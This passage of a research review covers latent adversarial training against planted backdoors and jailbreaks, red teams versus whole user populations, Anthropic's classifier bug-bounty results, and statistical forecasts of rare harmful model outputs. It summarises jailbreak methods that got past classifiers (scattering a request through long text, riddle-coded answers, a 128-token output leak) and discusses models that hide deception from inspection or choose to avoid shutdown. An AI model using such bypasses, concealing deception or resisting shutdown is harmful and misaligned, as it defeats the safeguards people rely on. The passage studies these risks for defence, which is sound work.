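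The text-generation results were mixed. The researchers planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments with different training data. Training against latent attacks removed the backdoors better than training against embedding attacks in one experiment and worse in the other. With some settings, all three methods, including random changes, strengthened a backdoor. The team found latent training less predictable than input training and sensitive to which layer the adversary attacks.

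They tried several layers and kept the one that gave good results on both ordinary and robust performance. That is reasonable for finding out what the method can achieve. But developers facing an unknown failure have no test for it, so they cannot choose the layer this way and may benefit less than these figures suggest.

### Steering toward a known harm

In the targeted experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests and compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also attacked the embeddings and deeper activations.

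| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
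| Score on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first six rows are attack success rates, so lower is better. The last row shows a drop of about two and a half percentage points in general knowledge. The final column adds two kinds of attack together, so it does not show how much the deeper one contributed.

These results are good evidence that robustness to latent attacks can carry over to text, since each attack in the table works on the model's inputs or on the start of its answer. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the training did at least as well as R2D2, which trains against GCG attacks, on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. For developers with a fixed budget, this efficiency is the strongest argument for latent attacks.

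Attack success rates of 3 or 7 per cent would still be intolerable when the stakes are high, and by the rule of three, even 300 attempts without a success would rule out only rates above 1 per cent. The researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge recorded were false alarms, so the true rates may be lower. But they also got past the safeguards by hand, with a short prompt that presented a harmful question as curiosity about history. None of the attacks was designed around this defence, whereas Nasr's team designed theirs around the 12 defences they broke.

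In the backdoor experiment, an outside model rated the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. When the trigger was present, one model scored −12.9 on average before any repair and −8.7 after ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Adding latent attacks raised the score to 2.7. In another model, the score with the trigger rose from −4.6 to 0.0, still well below the 3.9 that the repaired model earned without the trigger. Average safety scores cannot establish that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, as the paper suggests it does, because a model can have a high average and still do something terrible on one input in a million.

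The targeted adversary needs examples of harmful text, so it can't steer the model toward a kind of harm that nobody has described. Training against the untargeted version, which doesn't need such examples, worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

### Later work

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that existing latent methods train on too narrow a range of behaviour. If the adversary always steers toward prepared answers, many different changes to the activations may lead to much the same failure, and the model may learn little about other failures. The paper proposes an adversary that starts from plain harmful requests and looks for varied harmful responses instead of steering toward a prepared answer. It reports broader coverage and better robustness with no loss of usefulness. This addresses the problem of finding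 one failure of each kind, at least for harms that begin with a harmful request. To find cases where an agent misuses its access during an innocent task, the adversary would need a different starting point.

In 2025, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* compared latent training with ordinary safety training and with training on embedding attacks. After latent training, the model seemed to encode refusal in a more distributed way. Refusal that depends on many directions should be harder to disable with a single change, which fits the aim of the method. But it might also be harder for an overseer to inspect, and Hubinger's scheme depends on inspection.

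### From activations back to inputs

What developers want to know is how the model behaves on real inputs. A latent search covers a failing input x* only if some training example x produces activations close enough to it:

$$\|f(x^*)-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon.$$

If every input the system could receive satisfied this condition, and the model behaved well under every permitted change, no input could make it fail. This would be the shorter proof that Christiano described. In practice, neither assumption is easy to establish. A strange input may produce activations far from any in the training set. A search of 16 gradient steps finds one bad change, not necessarily the worst, so a model that withstands it may still fail under another change of the same size.

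The search also includes states that no input can cause. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it lets the adversary compensate for failing inputs the developers never found. But the model also uses some of its capacity to learn how to behave in states that will never occur, which may partly explain the loss in general knowledge on Llama-3. When the same method was used to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the model's general knowledge score fell from 46.7 to 43.9 per cent. The same removal without latent attacks left the score at 45.6 per cent.

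Impossible states also make the overseer's job harder. With a real input, the overseer can read the request and decide whether the answer was catastrophic. After the adversary has altered the activations, the model may in effect be responding to a different situation from the one described in the input. For example, a medical assistant with altered activations might treat a routine question as an emergency and recommend a drastic treatment that would be right in an emergency but lethal otherwise. The answer is catastrophic given the text of the question, but training the model to avoid it could make the model hesitate in a real emergency.

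Sheshadri's team largely avoided this difficulty by choosing harmful behaviors that are wrong in almost any context, such as helping someone build a weapon. This approach suits a model with a short list of forbidden outputs better than it suits an agent, because deleting a file or transferring money may be correct in one situation and disastrous in another. Christiano's definition of catastrophe covers only plausible situations that a system ought to handle, and nobody has a reliable way to translate an arbitrary set of activations back into a situation.

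Training against attacks on activations may also change where a failure is hidden. Another commenter on Jermyn's post asked why this training wouldn't push a model toward more encrypted internals, which would resist the Surgeon without making the model any safer. Jermyn agreed that it could, though he hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn. In Goldwasser's signature backdoor, the adversary would only have to set the result of the signature check to "valid", but a program scrambled like the one in ARC's impossibility result need not contain a single value that the adversary could change to trigger the failure.

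For this reason, Jermyn thought that latent training had to begin before a model learned to deceive. Early deception might consist of a switch connected to a simple detector of whether the model is in training, which the Surgeon could find. He thought the method could no longer make a model safe once its deception was robust. This approach depends on deception developing gradually. A model that learned to deceive suddenly, or that somebody else had already trained, might never pass through the stage at which the switch is easy to find.

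Christiano had a similar worry about any training that relies on looking inside a model. Each round may remove only the failures that the developers' tools can find. If developers saw a potential catastrophe this way and had any doubt about their tools, he advised them to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project instead of training the failure away and carrying on.

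## Can any adversary match the search done by a whole deployment population?

Latent attacks reduce the compute an adversary needs for its search, but the adversary still has to compete with everyone who uses the system after release. Those users will also find failures, mostly by accident. Christiano argued in 2018 that deployment is bound to expose types of failure that training missed, because the world is so much more complex than any training procedure.

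### The doubling argument

Suppose, he wrote, that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 10th then takes 17 minutes, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. An adversary that searches for T seconds finds about log₂ T failures, so one that searches a million times longer finds only

$$\log_2(10^6\,T)-\log_2 T=\log_2 10^6\approx 20$$

more. That is a poor return on a million times the effort, but in a high-stakes setting one of the 20 may be enough.

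Suppose a developer hires a red team of 100 people to attack a system for 40 hours each. In those 14.4 million seconds, they find 23 kinds of failure. After release, 100 million people each use the system for ten minutes a day. Over a year, that adds up to 2.2 × 10¹³ seconds, about 1.5 million times as long as the red team spent. If a second of ordinary use were as good a test as a second of attack, users would come across 44 kinds of failure, including 21 that the red team missed.

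Some of those 21 would be common. If the Nth kind occurs once every 2ᴺ seconds on average, the 24th, which the red team only just missed, would occur 1.3 million times in the year.

Christiano chose the number 2ᴺ as an illustration and had no measurements behind it. Software engineers have since measured something very similar.

### Diminishing returns in software testing

Fuzzing tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. By 2020 Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for several years and had found about 27,000 bugs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how many more bugs a tester would find with more machines.

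They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To simulate more machines, they divided the time taken to reach each discovery by two, four, eight and so on. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so the real returns would be worse than they calculated.

In one set of tests on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities found in a fixed time. A straight-line fit accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation. Finding the same vulnerabilities again was much easier, and 512 machines took less than a minute to do what took one machine five hours and 40 minutes.

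Böhme and Falk illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google now has running, would find at most about five more in a month. If the pattern continued, an attacker with a million times as many machines as Google would find about 15 bugs, which is not far from Christiano's 20.

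The explanation is that some kinds of bug are much rarer than others. If kind i turns up with probability pᵢ on each input, the expected number of kinds found after n inputs is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

A kind with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in the first 10,000 inputs but will almost certainly appear within ten million. If a program has the same number of kinds in each tenfold range of probability, such as one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, then every tenfold increase in testing uncovers the same number of new kinds.

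The pattern breaks down if only one kind of failure is left. The chance of finding it then grows almost in proportion to the search, until it reaches about 63 per cent. For example, if the developer's search had a one in a million chance of finding it, an attacker who searches a million times as much has a 63 per cent chance. The small number of extra failures that a larger search finds should therefore give little comfort to developers of a high-stakes system, who need to know how likely it is to find any at all.

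A slowing search can also speed up again. On libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, one fuzzer began to reach new code faster than its earlier results suggested. Böhme and Falk kept it running for three months and found that its results followed two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. A developer who extrapolated from the first line would have underestimated how much was left to find.

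These results compare two searchers who use the same method. Several security researchers who commented on the findings pointed out that a better fuzzer can help more than additional machines. For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of valid inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computation. Böhme and Falk agreed that testers need a smarter search when the current one stops finding bugs.

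### Volume and skill

A red team is more skilled at finding failures than a user population, but the population supplies more inputs. The population's effective search is the number of its inputs multiplied by how effective the average input is at exposing failures. Most users want something ordinary, such as a recipe or working code, so an average second of use is a much weaker test than a second of deliberate attack. The table repeats the example of 100 million users with different assumptions about how much weaker ordinary use is.

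| Value of a second of use, relative to a second of attack | Kinds of failure that users meet | Kinds the red team missed | Occurrences of the 24th kind in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44 | 21 | 1.3 million |
| One thousandth | 34 | 11 | 1,300 |
| One millionth | 24 | 1 | 1.3 |
| One hundred-millionth | 17 | 0 | 0.01 |

The red team can match the population only if each second of its search is about 1.5 million times as productive as a second of the population's. Even that would not provide the guarantee discussed earlier, which required the equivalent of 300 tests for every expected use.

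The table also assumes that users are equally inefficient at finding every kind of failure. But some groups of users may routinely trigger a kind that no attacker would think of, for example by mixing two languages in one sentence or pasting in the output of an obscure program. The red team may have no advantage in finding failures of that kind.

A large population is more varied than any red team, and variety matters separately from the number of attempts. In the prompt injection contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, but no single participant who tried them all did. The population also keeps searching for as long as the system is in service, and attackers get better tools over that time.

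Users can also share what they find. In a small fuzzing experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that learn from their own discoveries. Without sharing, these fuzzers did not scale much better than fuzzers that learn nothing. Pooling their discoveries made a very large difference. Attackers who post their successful prompts online create a similar pool.

Some situations arise without anyone choosing them, such as when a server fails halfway through a task or two automated systems start answering each other. Being good at imagining what an attacker would do is of limited help in predicting these situations.

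### A private test and a public one

Anthropic has run two tests that come fairly close to comparing a red team with a larger public. In both, attackers tried to get past classifiers that read a user's inputs and the model's outputs and block anything that would help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject.

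*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private test. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They knew how the defence was built and could earn up to $15,000 by getting a model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants worked 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports, but no method obtained answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with as little as half the detail an unprotected model would give.

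The prototype in this test was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then reworked the classifiers, and the new version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a model behind its classifiers for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes the results.

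| | Private test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Average hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The defence held for the first five days, but in the final two, four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

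The public found a universal jailbreak and the hired attackers did not, but the two groups attacked different versions of the system. The public version had fewer questions and an automatic grader that immediately told people whether an answer was detailed enough. These differences could explain the result, and so could chance. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only a rate above one in about 1,600 hours. At that rate the public would have found two or three in 3,700 hours, so finding one is compatible with the private result even if the two systems were equally strong. Two months of private testing by nearly 200 people did not rule out a break within a week of opening the system to the public.

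Counting only universal jailbreaks may also make a defence look stronger than it is. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasons that a weapon takes many steps and an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 per cent.

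That reasoning applies better to a lone attacker than to a population. No single report in the private test answered all ten questions, but every question was answered in at least four reports by the looser standard, which required only half the detail. Someone who collected all the reports would therefore have had some answer to every question. Those answers may have been poor, because Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring participants had mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions to sound harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points through volume.

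### Later versions of the defence

Anthropic kept paying people to attack the classifiers as it improved them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. It counts a break as "high-risk" when one method gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Breaks that answered all eight questions |
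|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on only a few breaks. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the last two versions. Queries are a rough unit too, since one attacker may send thousands while refining a single idea.

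The third version best shows that more skilled attackers can find jailbreaks that another group misses, even after many queries. People in the bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

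Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one person who broke it needed 30 hours. A real population can supply that much time quickly. If one in 100,000 of a service's 100 million users attacks it seriously for two hours a day, 1,000 attackers spend 2,000 hours a day, more than the whole test. If they are only a tenth as effective as the paid attackers, they need about nine days to match it. However, Anthropic's testers were paid to persist and got better feedback than real attackers would. Anthropic points out that people in the public test could check an answer with the grader, whereas someone who wanted a weapon would have to try the instructions.

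### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures what skilled attackers in the population can do. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts took ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, but more than seven hours with another released six months later.

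Much of that difference arose because the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the experts had to invent a new method for the second system. If they had published that method, the next attacker might have needed only minutes to break the system, until the developer fixed the weakness. The time to find a first break is therefore a poor guide to how long later attackers will need.

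Seven hours is far less than the thousands that Anthropic's participants spent. The systems and the standards of success differed, so we can't use these figures to measure exactly how much more productive experts are. But the figures fit the evidence from the classifier tests that a few very skilled people can find what a much larger group misses.

The AI Security Institute found that more capable models were not reliably safer. It compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it worked on with Gray Swan AI. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues had found that more capable models were harder for automated attackers to break, but those attackers had fixed methods and a small budget. People in a competition can change their approach when the first one fails. The institute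 concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

### What earlier tests had missed

Developers usually concentrate that effort on a few subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works at the institute, said that its experts needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Because of this unevenness, he said, a new model often looks very robust in its system card, where the developer publishes its test results, but people then quickly post examples of toxic output. The tests may have been accurate for the requests they covered, but users could make other requests.

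In Anthropic's private test, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the fault was in the software around the classifiers. After a classifier flagged an answer, that software could still send the user up to 128 more tokens. Searching for inputs that fool the classifier would not have revealed this, because the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend attacking the complete system as people will use it. Christiano's adversary attacks the agent, so it would have missed this failure unless the delivery software was also part of its target.

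Further testing exposed two structural weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, and the input classifier did not recognise it. Others had the model answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The output classifier could not interpret these answers because it never saw the question, a problem that retraining on more examples could not have fully solved. Cunningham and colleagues responded by having one classifier read the question and answer together.

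Some of these breaks were more serious than others. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent on a set of difficult science questions without either attack, 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who uses these methods therefore gets worse help, though the large difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that somebody may find a method that reduces the model's capability less.

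In all these cases the missed failures were survivable. The attackers reported what they found, and the developers could repair it.

### The laboratory's advantages

Developers have better access to their model than its users do, and they can run millions of automated attacks if a program can judge the outputs. They can match a whole deployment population only if these advantages make their search productive enough to offset the larger number of inputs that users submit.

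So far, the measured gains are 3,100-fold for Uesato and colleagues' learned search and nearly 30,000-fold for Redwood's contractors. Both are well below the 1.5 million-fold gain in the example, though larger gains would be possible if failures were rarer.

Privileged access helps most with failures whose causes lie inside the model. It would not have revealed the 128 extra tokens, and it cannot reveal which websites, customers or other AI systems a model will encounter. Developers need a realistic copy of the model's surroundings or evidence from actual use to learn about these.

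One commenter on Christiano's 2018 post thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find every type of failure, but that it would be hard to know that it had. When such an adversary stops finding failures, the developers see the same result whether it has found every type or run out of ideas.

### Staged release

A developer can also let the population do some of the searching under controlled conditions, by releasing a system to a small group and admitting more people if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's public test was similar, and it exposed a universal jailbreak before the company put the new method into production.

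Staging does not change the chance that an unaltered system will get through all its uses without a catastrophe. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with uses in place of hours, a system that has had a million uses without a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of reaching a billion. If the developer gets there in three stages, each multiplying the total number of uses by ten, the system has a one in ten chance of passing each stage, and so still a one in a thousand chance of passing all three. A more optimistic starting assumption would change these numbers, but the chance of passing every stage would still equal the chance without staging.

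Releasing a system in stages gives the developer a chance to stop and fix a failure before the system reaches more people, since a small group may encounter a mild form of it first. This depends on the failure having a mild form that somebody notices. The early users must also resemble the later ones. A group of trusted customers contains few attackers, so a system could pass every early stage and encounter its first determined attacker only when it opens to everyone.

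Delaying a failure can be useful even if it eventually happens. The AI Security Institute expects developers of less protected models to catch up with any dangerous capability as the cost of building such models falls. Strong defences on the most capable systems give governments and others time to prepare for misuse, a period some call an "adaptation buffer". This is a reason to slow down attackers who want information, but it applies less well to a system that might cause a disaster by itself, unless people use the time to make the disaster survivable.

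### Rapid repair

For ordinary software, companies accept that users and attackers will find some bugs first. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a tradeoff between the cost of more fuzzing, which requires machines and people to handle the bugs, and the cost of responding later to vulnerabilities that more fuzzing would have caught. A company can compare the two costs and stop when another round of testing is no longer worth it. This works because responding to a vulnerability has a price the company can afford.

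AI developers rely on repair too. Anthropic says that in real use, unlike in its public test, it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. This is a strong reply for the misuse the classifiers are meant to prevent, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak still has to ask many questions and then carry out the work. The developer may therefore have days or weeks between the first forbidden answer and any physical harm.

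Repair helps more when the failure is common. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and takes two days to notice and fix a new kind of failure. A kind that occurs once in a million requests happens ten times a day, so it causes 20 failures before the repair instead of 3,650 in a year. A kind that occurs once in a billion requests happens about every 100 days, so the first occurrence, which no repair could have prevented, may cause most of its damage in the first year.

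In the example with 100 million users, if every second of use were as good a test as a second of attack, the kinds of failure that the red team missed would cause about 2.6 million failures in a year. Perfect, instant repair after the first failure of each kind would reduce that to about 20. This would be an enormous improvement if people could survive the failures and put them right, but if each one were a catastrophe in the sense used here, the developer would have failed at the first.

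According to the AI Security Institute, developers also cannot patch models whose weights anyone can download, because they no longer host them. It adds that users can remove the trained refusals with little effort and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can therefore fix only the failures it finds before release, while the population can keep searching for as long as copies exist.

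Even on a hosted system, the developer has to notice the failure. Participants in Anthropic's tests had a financial reason to report what they found, but someone who wants to use a break has a reason to keep quiet. If the method works without triggering the classifiers, monitoring for repeated alarms will not reveal it.

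## Can the risk be estimated without finding a failing input?

Developers can't test a model on as many inputs as it will receive in deployment, but they may be able to learn more from each test. The rule of three treats all tests without a failure the same, even though a model that had a one in a thousand chance of giving a harmful answer came much closer to failing than one that had a one in a trillion chance. Developers who can measure how close each test came to failure can try to predict failures that none of their tests produced.

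### Elicitation probabilities

A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model samples its answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a model would behave in a deployment much larger than the test.

Developers can measure p directly by sending the same query many times and counting the bad answers, but this takes millions of answers if p is one in a million. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so developers can instead choose a harmful sentence in advance, feed it to the model after the query, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This takes one pass through the network, whether the result is one half or 10⁻²⁰.

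Measuring the probability of one harmful sentence takes little compute, but the model could give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. The probability of that sentence is therefore a lower limit on the probability of harm.

### Extending the line

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p gives a rough idea of the most dangerous query in a thousand. For a deployment of a million queries, developers need to know about the most dangerous query in a million, which their test probably doesn't include.

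Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. They use extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a random sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, after converting each probability to a score:

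$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher p gives a higher ψ. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially as ψ rises. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

$$\psi_n = c + d\log n,$$

where c and d are constants. On a graph of ψ against the logarithm of the number of queries, this is a straight line. Developers can fit it to their test results and extend it to the size of the deployment.

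Suppose the top query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so ψ rises by about 0.41 for each tenfold increase in queries.

| Query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
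| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the model answers each query once, the same line implies about 1.3 failures in a million queries. A thousand ordinary tests would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a failure. More than 90 per cent of the expected failures come from the most dangerous thousandth of queries, which a test of that size hardly samples.

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If p for the top query in 1,000 were about three times lower, the forecast for the top query in a million would fall from 6.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and if it were about three times higher, the forecast would rise to 20 per cent. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores instead of two, but they acknowledge that chance differences between test sets still affect the result, and that a test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where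 the linear relationship holds.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The team measured the probability that each query would make a model produce a chosen harmful sentence, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many, then compared the forecasts with the measured values.

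Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest p in 72 per cent of cases. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, the figure was 86 per cent. The team compared the Gumbel method with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The log-normal forecasts were too low in 72 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence.

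Although 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The log-normal model's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72 per cent figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of over 3,000 on average.

The team also tested whether the method works when any harmful answer counts. They sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword that would make each answer useful to an attacker. When no test query had a p above one half but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly exceeded one half 75 per cent of the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off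 by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. A model's choice between two options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

Forecasts can also help an adversary decide how to use its budget. Jones and colleagues gave a red team the choice between a model that writes better attack queries and one that can write more of them on the same budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. The figure rose to 79 per cent when the choice changed the highest p more than a hundredfold.

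In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not adapt to the model's answers. The experiments also stopped at 90,000 queries for the highest p, because the team could not run nearly enough queries to check a forecast for a billion. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions, but they did not test this.

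### Sampling from an unsafe copy

To forecast harm in any wording, developers need a way to measure p that takes less compute than sending each query thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Uesato and colleagues used the same idea when they oversampled dangerous starting positions and weighted the failures down. Angell, Singhal and colleagues apply the oversampling to the answers to a fixed query.

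The researchers first make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare its average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction while the model writes. The unsafe copy gives harmful answers much more often. Each harmful answer x then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

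where k is the number of sampled answers and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. For example, an answer that the unsafe copy writes once in 100 attempts and the original once in a million counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

If the copy differs greatly from the original, a few answers can receive very large weights and make the estimate unreliable. The researchers therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or use the copy to generate only the first few tokens and the original to generate the rest. A program chooses the settings using a tenth of the queries.

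The team tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴.

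That last claim is hard to verify with their data. If the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples will contain one on average, but a single harmful answer is compatible with any true rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also excludes requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, this excludes more than four fifths of the requests, including those where harmful answers are rarest.

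Small changes in the wording of a request made a large difference to the estimated risk. The team had another model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of harm from about one in a million to 19 per cent. For another, to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original and 14 per cent for the most dangerous rewrite. An estimate for one query therefore gives little idea of the risk from people who ask for the same thing in other words.

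Angell and colleagues then estimated the risk across queries. They used 30 per cent of the rewrites to predict how often groups drawn from the other 70 per cent would contain a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were close, but this test was easier than a real deployment because the random split probably put rewrites of the same request in both parts.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Building the unsafe copy also requires examples of harmful behaviour, which may be hard to obtain for a failure nobody has seen.

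### Rarer events

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no examples of the failure. Iterative unalignment changes the model's weights step by step to make the failure more common, guided by a score that rises as an answer gets closer to failing. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the method strengthens this penalty when a few answers start to dominate the estimate.

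The researchers tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In the simplest setting, where the event depends on whether certain tokens appear in the output, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation needed to alter the model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

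These savings are much larger than the 10- to 20-fold reduction on harmful requests, but the events were chosen because their probabilities could be checked, and most catastrophes are harder to define than the presence of a token. Developers would also have to allow for error in the estimate. If they need p to be below 10⁻¹¹ and expect errors of up to a factor of 16, they would need an estimate below about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

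An altered model may also learn only the easiest way to fail. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, the second 100 times as often as the first. If the altered model produces only the first, the estimate will be about 100 times too low, and the samples will not show what is missing. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It resembles the difficulty of finding every kind of failure, except that the search is over answers to a single query.

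Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model rather than an altered one. They have it write many answers at once and pause at intervals. At each pause, they use the model's activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copy answers from the sparsely filled groups and drop some from the crowded ones. The copies split the original answer's weight equally, so if an answer that represents one thousandth of the total becomes ten copies, each represents one ten-thousandth.

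Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers. But a poor grouping makes it less precise, and a method that is correct on average can still return zero in most runs and a large overestimate in a few. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, which repeatedly makes small changes to answers and uses a score to guide them toward the event. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found none of them.

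### Estimating without an example

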